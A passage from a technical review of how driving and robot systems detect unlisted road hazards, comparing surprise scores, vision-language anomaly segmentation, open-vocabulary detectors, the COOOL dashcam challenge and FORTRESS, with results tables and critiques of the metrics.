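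This model was early in training, and neither score beat guessing. The local score was right on 71 pairs and the global one on 66. After full training, the two scores agreed on about 89% of pairs, though accuracy was still near 50%. The scores also differed in better models. On tests of whether objects move continuously, one model's accuracy fell from about 80% with the global score to 54% with the local one, so much of its apparent success had come from elsewhere in the picture. A larger model's accuracy rose from 68% to 73%.

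The local score can be used to diagnose a model but not as an alarm, because it requires someone to mark the important patches in advance, and a car would have to find them itself.

### Is surprising the same as dangerous?

All these scores measure a departure from the stored scenes or from a prediction, but danger depends on what will happen if the car or robot carries on. The keyboard beside the drone's landing site was surprising but harmless, as were the unusual buildings and the unfamiliar routes in CARLA. Pedestrians close to a car are familiar and fairly predictable, but hitting one could be fatal.

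A second stage like AESOP's language model can dismiss harmless surprises, but it runs only after an alarm, so it never examines a familiar hazard. The fast check can catch such a hazard only if the stored scenes include no situations of that kind. In CARLA, most of the distance checks by Ronecker and colleagues missed the stop sign on the billboard for this reason.

A static unlisted object poses a different problem for prediction error. Once a mattress in the lane is part of the visible context, a good model will predict it in the next frame too, and a better model would make the alarm even weaker. The mattress's first appearance may cause some error, but from a distance it covers only a few pixels and grows gradually, so the error may never jump clearly.

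A score that compares each moment with the recent past has a similar weakness. Gorlo, Wise and colleagues (2026), in *Worth Remembering*, used one to choose which moments a robot should store in its memory:

s = average over coordinates of |z − μ| / σ

Here z is V-JEPA 2's current embedding, and μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of each coordinate over the last 64 embeddings. This resembles a Mahalanobis distance that ignores correlations and uses only those 64 embeddings as its ordinary data. If a mattress raises one coordinate from its usual 0 to 0.5 and σ is 0.1, that coordinate contributes 5 to the average. If the view then stays the same for 64 more frames, μ becomes 0.5 and the contribution drops to zero, even though the mattress is still there.

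That behaviour is useful for choosing what a robot should remember. When the robot used surprise to choose which 1.7% of frames to store, it answered 79.6% of questions about its past correctly, compared with 76.1% when it stored the same number at random. An alarm works better if it compares each frame with a fixed collection of ordinary scenes, because the distance then stays high for as long as the mattress is in view, provided the mattress changes the embedding enough.

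A result from Hristov and colleagues complicates the argument about static objects. They took videos of colliding and moving objects and repeated a single frame throughout each 16-frame stretch, which should make the content trivial to predict. In about 84% of stretches, the error for the moving original was no higher than the average error for the frozen versions. The cause is unclear because repeating a frame removes the motion but also changes what the clip shows. Unlike the frozen clips, the view of a mattress from a moving car changes from frame to frame, and none of these studies of prediction error tested a static unlisted object on a road.

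Researchers who want a score for danger have had to use words again. In *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*, Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025) had a language model list ten general kinds of failure for each setting, such as "Near Human" or "High Temperature". Their program embeds a written description of each place the robot might enter and rejects the place if its description is closer to one of these failures than descriptions of safe places usually are. For example, it accepted a ladder but rejected a person standing on one, because of the risk of injuring a worker.

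On data from a four-legged robot in a room under construction, this method reached 90% accuracy with the best of three text networks, averaging its accuracy on safe descriptions and on unsafe ones. The other two networks reached 73% and 66%, so the choice of network matters a lot. With only similarity to the word "Safe" instead of the ten failures, the best result was 63%. The method assumes that most dangers belong to a few kinds that a language model can foresee, even if the particular object is new. It also needs an object detector to supply a description of that object.

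## How well do these methods find rare hazards in real scenes?

In road images, methods that use a vision-language encoder find unlisted objects about as well as the best methods without language, and do worse on some tests. Most of these tests contain ordinary things in unusual places, such as animals on a road. Results are much weaker when a system must also name what it found. In a competition on dashcam videos, the second-placed system scored 16% for naming hazards, even though the organisers had drawn a box around every object.

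### Why whole-picture scores do not carry over

A detector that scores whole pictures may be of little use on a road, partly because the hazard can be tiny. COOOL, the dashcam collection on which Greer and colleagues tried their hazard captions, has more than 10,000 boxes smaller than 50 by 50 pixels. A 50-by-50 box covers 0.27% of a 1,280-by-720 frame. CLIP's usual preprocessing shrinks the frame's shorter side to 224 pixels, which leaves the object about 16 pixels wide, or one patch out of 196. It then crops the frame to a square, removing 44% of it, including any hazard near the left or right edge.

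A road scene contains many listed objects, so by the usual definition the scene counts as known even if it contains an unlisted mattress. Even if a whole-picture detector raised an alarm, the car would still need the mattress's location to steer around it.

Researchers score parts of the picture. Anomaly segmentation scores each pixel by how likely it is to belong to an unlisted object. Object detection proposes boxes and scores each one.

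### Computing a score for each pixel

Reichard, Brasch and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Guided Open-World Anomaly Segmentation*, compare CLIP's patch embeddings, as GL-MCM does, with a list of class names. Theirs come from Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes with 19 labelled classes such as road, car and sky. They first train CLIP further on Cityscapes so that its patch embeddings match these names better. Their system, Clipomaly, converts each location's similarities into probabilities p₁, …, p₁₉ with a softmax at τ = 1, then computes the entropy:

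entropy = −(p₁·log p₁ + … + p₁₉·log p₁₉)

Entropy is highest, at 2.944, when a location is equally similar to all 19 names. When the similarities differ by only a few tenths, entropy is approximately log 19 minus half their variance, so, like MCM, it does not reflect how high the similarities are overall. A location with a similarity of 0.6 to "road" and 0.1 to the other names gets 2.936.

Because these differences are so small, the program rescales the values within each picture to run from 0 to 1. It then treats the 10% of pixels with the highest entropy as unknown and the 10% with the lowest as known. A standard algorithm called graph cut draws a boundary between them. This suits a large animal in the foreground, but if the hazard covers 0.27% of the frame, at least 97% of the pixels initially treated as unknown are ordinary.

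Clipomaly corrects some of these errors by finding a word that fits the unknown region. It adds the word to the 19 names, and a segmentation network then assigns every pixel to one of the 20. Only pixels assigned to the new word count as unknown in the final result.

VL-Anomaly, which He, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation*, describe, relies less on CLIP. Its score for a pixel is

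score = 1 − max (0.7·cₖ + 0.2·tₖ + 0.1·gₖ)

where the maximum is over the 19 classes. cₖ is an ordinary segmentation network's confidence that the pixel belongs to class k. tₖ is the similarity between the pixel's features and the text embedding of the class, and gₖ is CLIP's similarity between the whole picture and the class. Training pulls the features of each pixel towards the text embedding of its correct class. As in CoOp, the words around the class name are learned.

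The last term, gₖ, has the same value at every pixel, so it can't show where a hazard is. It can only favour one class over another across the whole picture. If CLIP's similarities range from 0.15 to 0.30, it changes the comparison between two classes by at most 0.015.

### Results on unlisted road obstacles

This field treats unlisted pixels as the positives, so FPR95 here measures false alarms. It is the share of ordinary pixels that a system flags when its threshold catches 95% of the unlisted ones. AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, is essentially average precision, computed over pixels instead of driving clips. Random guessing gives an AUPR equal to the share of unlisted pixels in the images, often below 1%.

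VL-Anomaly, by He and colleagues, builds on Mask2Anomaly, a segmentation method that doesn't use language, so comparing the two shows what language adds. Both were trained on outlier images that the researchers generated from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. All figures are percentages.

| Test pictures | AUPR: Mask2Anomaly | AUPR: VL-Anomaly | FPR95: Mask2Anomaly | FPR95: VL-Anomaly |
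|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadAnomaly | 79.7 | 79.2 | 13.2 | 12.9 |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomalies | 88.7 | 95.1 | 14.6 | 3.5 |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacles | 93.3 | 91.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Fishyscapes Static | 90.4 | 90.7 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found | 46.0 | 69.5 | 4.4 | 8.4 |

He and colleagues report that their system reduces average FPR95 on the first three sets from 9.3% to 5.7%. The whole reduction comes from the second row, whose figures presumably rest on ten pictures, since the correct answers for the other 100 are not public. On the same set, ODIN, a 2017 method without language, reached 3.6%. For RoadAnomaly, their comparison also includes JSRNet, an older method without language, which had a much higher AUPR of 94.4% but did far worse on the two SegmentMeIfYouCan sets.

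Lost & Found is the more informative case because it shows real scenes with small objects on the road. Adding language raised AUPR by 23.5 points but nearly doubled the false alarms at the 95% threshold (FPR95). Both can happen because AUPR rises when the clearest obstacle pixels are ranked first, while FPR95 depends on the least clear ones. Text matching may have made most obstacles stand out more while making a few look like a listed class. Adding the whole-picture term made little difference to AUPR (69.7% to 69.5%) or FPR95 (9.2% to 8.4%), and it slowed the system from 7.9 to 6.7 frames per second.

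An FPR95 of 8.4% is still high for a small obstacle. If 0.73% of pixels belong to obstacles, the precision formula from the example of the car's camera gives

0.0073 · 0.95 / (0.0073 · 0.95 + 0.9927 · 0.084) = 7.7%

At this threshold, about one flagged pixel in 13 would belong to an obstacle. With Mask2Anomaly it would be about one in seven.

Reichard and colleagues used no outlier images. The next table compares Clipomaly on RoadAnomaly with two methods that use neither language nor outlier images. Overlap measures how well the predicted area matches the true one, calculated separately for unlisted and listed pixels and then averaged.

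| Method | AUPR | FPR95 | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipomaly, words from an image tagger | 84.7 | 14.9 | 57.8 |
| Clipomaly, words from WordNet | 76.5 | 27.4 | 53.0 |
| UNO | 82.4 | 9.2 | – |
| Maskomaly | 70.9 | 12.9 | 45.0 |

Clipomaly has the best AUPR but more false alarms than UNO and Maskomaly. On the 100 SegmentMeIfYouCan images with hidden labels, however, UNO beats Clipomaly on both AUPR (96.1% to 92.2%) and FPR95 (2.3% to 8.8%, where lower is better). Reichard and colleagues argue that false alarms matter less in their system because every flagged pixel also gets a meaningful name. The names would help a planner that can tell a "puddle" from a "fox", but a planner that brakes for anything unlisted would still brake for false alarms.

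### A good pixel score can miss the small hazard

Large objects dominate pixel scores. Suppose a set of pictures contains a cow that covers 300 by 300 pixels and a lost exhaust pipe that covers 50 by 50. The pipe makes up 2.7% of the unlisted pixels, so a threshold that catches 95% of those pixels can miss the pipe completely.

In *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation*, Rai, Karthik and colleagues (2025) therefore also score whole obstacles. Their F1 score combines the share of obstacles a system finds with the share of its detections that are real, and it counts every obstacle equally, whatever its size. They tested 11 existing methods and two of their own on videos from the full Lost & Found collection. None of these methods uses language. Three of the results, in percent, show how little the two kinds of score agree.

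| Method | AUROC | FPR95 | F1 per obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC-SAM2 | 98.4 | 6.2 | 14.7 |
| Max Logit | 90.5 | 36.1 | 44.3 |
| EAM | 84.2 | 93.3 | 46.7 |

Of the three methods, CC-SAM2, one of Rai and colleagues' own, is by far the best at ranking pixels but by far the worst at marking out obstacles. EAM is the best at marking out obstacles and the worst at ranking pixels. VL-Anomaly's gains also shrink on measures of how well a method marks out objects. Its F1 is 48.7% on the SegmentMeIfYouCan anomalies and 70.1% on the obstacles, compared with 48.6% and 69.8% for Mask2Anomaly.

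### Did anyone have to think of the hazard?

VL-Anomaly doesn't need names for hazards, but the outlier images it trains on come from COCO, whose classes include cows and elephants. Half of RoadAnomaly's pictures show animals, so the training images probably included some of the kinds of objects that the system was meant to detect as unfamiliar.

Clipomaly's entropy map needs neither names nor examples of hazards. The final decision also needs a word for the hazard, because a pixel counts as unknown only if the new word fits it better than "road", "car" and the other listed names. An approximate word may be enough. But the WordNet version first selects candidate words by their similarity to the embedding of the whole picture, which a small hazard barely affects, so a fitting word may never become a candidate. The image tagger's words had an average similarity of 0.69 to the names people gave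 the objects, where 1 is a perfect match, and the WordNet words had 0.44. Some low scores come from overly specific words, such as "Indian elephant" for an elephant.

Both systems also searched for objects that are common on the web, such as elephants. Their results, like those of the standard tests, therefore provide little evidence of how well these methods find objects that are rare in the encoder's training data.

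### Boxes for objects outside the vocabulary

In *OOVDet*, Su, Huang and Chen (2026) tried to give an object detector a "none of these" class without using real outlier images. They started from RegionCLIP, which proposes boxes and compares each box's embedding with the embeddings of the class names. OOVDet adds a text embedding for everything outside the vocabulary.

Su and colleagues make the "unknown" embedding by first collecting many phrasings for each listed class and modelling their text embeddings as a Gaussian distribution. They then add noise to the phrasings and keep the result furthest from the listed classes by Mahalanobis distance, so the "unknown" embedding lies where no listed class is likely to be.

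The detector also needs examples of unknown objects for training, so the program treats the three most uncertain object boxes in each batch of training pictures as unknown. An extra loss term penalises these boxes when their embeddings fall where those of listed objects are dense.

The tests use two standard collections of everyday photographs, with some classes left off the list. Recall here is the share of unlisted objects that the detector finds and marks as unknown. The best rival in the table is the method with the highest recall among 12 others.

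| Test | Listed classes | Unlisted classes | Recall: RegionCLIP | Recall: best rival | Recall: OOVDet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | 15 | 5 | 45.1 | 47.7 | 56.4 |
| COCO | 40 | 40 | 16.8 | 22.8 | 27.6 |

OOVDet also mistook fewer unlisted objects for listed ones, 4,222 on COCO compared with 8,252 for RegionCLIP. But it missed almost three quarters of the unlisted objects in COCO, which were everyday things in ordinary photographs. Su and colleagues show example pictures from RoadAnomaly and the SegmentMeIfYouCan obstacles, but report no scores for them.

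The results also depend heavily on the width of the region that counts as "near" a listed object. On VOC, recall was 69.3% at a width of 0.1, 0.3% at 0.3, 56.4% at 0.8 and 73.3% at 0.9. Su and colleagues chose 0.8, which gave the best accuracy on listed classes. A user who can test only on listed objects could not tell whether a new detector's recall was near 0.3% or near 73%.

OOVDet comes closest to detecting hazards that nobody anticipated, but it can't flag an object unless the program that proposes boxes has put a box around it.

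### Dashcam hazards in COOOL

The videos in COOOL (Challenge of Out-of-Label) are of poor quality, come from around the world and show hazards such as kangaroos, wild boar, smoke, plastic bags and fallen branches. For each frame, a system must decide whether the driver has already reacted, which of the marked objects are hazards, and what those hazards are. The organisers supply a box for every object and a number that links each object's boxes across frames, so COOOL doesn't test whether a system can find the objects.

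The organisers' baseline assumes that the hazard is the object nearest the centre of the frame. It cuts this object out, and the captioning model BLIP writes a sentence describing it. CLIP then adds the phrases from a fixed list that best match the picture.

*Zero-shot hazard identification in Autonomous Driving* (Picek, Čermák and Hanzl, 2024) describes the system that came second among 32 teams. It infers the driver's reaction from changes in the motion of the picture and in the size of the boxes around objects. It runs an ordinary image classifier on each object and flags as a hazard anything outside a few classes of normal traffic. Molmo, a model that answers questions about pictures, then suggests five likely names for each hazard. The scores below are percentages from the part of the test that decided the competition.

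| Task | Baseline | Picek and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Moment of the driver's reaction | 58.4 | 82.1 |
| Which objects are hazards | 22.1 | 57.0 |
| What the hazards are | 0.9 | 16.2 |
| Average | 27.1 | 51.8 |

The winning team averaged 57.3%. A program that assumes the driver has reacted from the first frame gets a reaction score of 68.8%, which is higher than the baseline's. Flagging every object as a hazard scored 35.5%. It should have scored 100% under the formula that Picek and colleagues print, so the competition presumably also penalised false alarms.

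The classifier made strange errors on small, blurred objects. One version called pedestrians "bulletproof vests". Another labelled 2% of the objects as sharks. It also mistook distant vehicles at night for tanks or clouds so often that the researchers added "tank" and "cloud" to the classes of normal traffic. This improved the score, but the system may now treat a cloud of smoke as normal traffic. The system also ignores objects that move less than their own width or height across the frame, which raised the score from 53.5% to 57.0%. This rule could discard a mattress far ahead in the car's own lane, because it would hardly move within the frame.

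Naming was the weakest part by far. Molmo scored 6.9% when prompted for a short sentence, and Picek and colleagues blame low resolution for part of the difficulty.

The flagging step doesn't depend on anyone having thought of the hazard, since the list contains only normal traffic. But it treats only objects off the list as hazards, so it flags every pedestrian and never flags a bus that is about to hit the car. The naming step does contain a hint, because the question to Molmo mentions "unusual hazards such as various animals on the road".

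### Can a generative model tell danger from oddity?

A generative model could check flagged objects and dismiss the harmless ones, as the language model does in Sinha and colleagues' two-stage monitor. *Hazard or Anomaly?* (Indukuri, Eskandari and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such models can tell hazards from anomalies when given the picture itself. It defines a hazard as something that would realistically cause immediate harm in normal interaction, and an anomaly as something that clearly violates expectations for its surroundings. A picture can show either, both or neither.

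They generated 610 pictures with AI from descriptions of construction sites, disasters and similar settings, and labelled them by unanimous agreement. They asked six models for two separate yes-or-no answers per picture, using an equal number of pictures from each of the four groups. Precision is the share of pictures called hazardous that were hazardous. The last column shows the share of harmless pictures that a model called hazardous, which equals recall · (1 − precision) / precision because half the pictures were hazardous. All figures are percentages.

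| Model and instructions | Hazard recall | Hazard precision | Harmless pictures called hazardous |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, reasoning step by step | 97 | 71 | 40 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, four solved examples | 88 | 82 | 19 |
| Ministral 3B, plain instructions | 94 | 60 | 63 |

The models seldom missed a hazard but often flagged one where there was none. In one picture from another collection, some mistook ketchup on a person for blood. The models were worse at recognising anomalies, where the best combined score of precision and recall was 74%, compared with 85% for hazards. The researchers also found it harder to agree on anomalies. Even the best combination of model and instructions got 23% of the yes-or-no answers wrong.

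Indukuri and colleagues conclude that the models mistake unusual scenes for dangerous ones. This is plausible, but their published scores don't separate false alarms on unusual pictures from those on ordinary ones. They do have evidence that distinguishing hazards from anomalies helps. On 200 pictures from an earlier study, plain instructions that defined the two separately gave more accurate answers than that study's instructions, which asked only whether a scene was dangerous.

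A false alarm rate of 19% would be a serious weakness in a second stage. If one in 100 objects flagged by the first stage were dangerous, only about 4% of those that Gemini 3 Flash called hazardous would actually be dangerous. All six models are weaker than today's strongest, which may do better. The pictures were also easier than most of COOOL's in one respect, because the researchers designed each scene to show its hazard or anomaly, while a hazard in dashcam footage may be only a few blurred pixels.

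This kind of judgement requires a general definition of a hazard rather than a list, and a model that has learned what an object can do. If the object was rare in training, the model may have to rely only on the object's odd appearance, and confusing oddity with danger would matter most in those cases.

### Listing the ways to fail in advance

Ganai and colleagues' FORTRESS system finds a safe way out after a separate monitor raises the first alarm. It compares descriptions of places with about ten general kinds of failure, and does most of its reasoning beforehand. A check takes about 0.01 seconds, compared with 0.5 to 3.2 seconds for querying a language model about each description.

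FORTRESS was fast without losing accuracy in most of its tests. On invented descriptions of scenes for a driverless taxi, it reached 90% accuracy with its best text network, averaged over safe and unsafe scenes. Asking a language model directly gave 61% to 86%.

A language model can also write the list of failures. Ganai and colleagues asked several models for up to 50 kinds of failure a drone might meet in a city, each described in no more than four words. The answers included "Loose Debris", "Large Animal Nearby" and "Unmarked Obstacle". Longer lists generally separated safe from unsafe descriptions better. The AUROC exceeded 90% with the best text networks, which was higher than with the researchers' own list.

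Longer lists also make the thresholds harder to set. FORTRESS calls a description unsafe if it is closer to any one failure than all but a share α of the known safe descriptions are. If the m failures on the list triggered false alarms independently, the overall share of safe descriptions rejected would be

1 − (1 − α)^m

With α at 5%, the overall false-alarm rate is 40% for ten independent failures and 92% for 50. Real failures overlap, so the true rates would be lower. But keeping the overall rate at 5% with 50 independent failures would require an α of 0.1%, and so at least 1,000 safe descriptions to set each threshold. The AUROC doesn't reflect this problem, because Ganai and colleagues varied α to compute it.

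A failure as broad as "Unmarked Obstacle" could cover a mattress on the road, much like the catch-all captions that Greer and colleagues tried. The object detector that produces the descriptions depends more on someone having thought of the object beforehand. FORTRESS uses detectors such as OWL-ViT, which searches an image for objects from a supplied list of names. If neither "mattress" nor another fitting name is on that list, the mattress can't be matched to any of the 50 failures.
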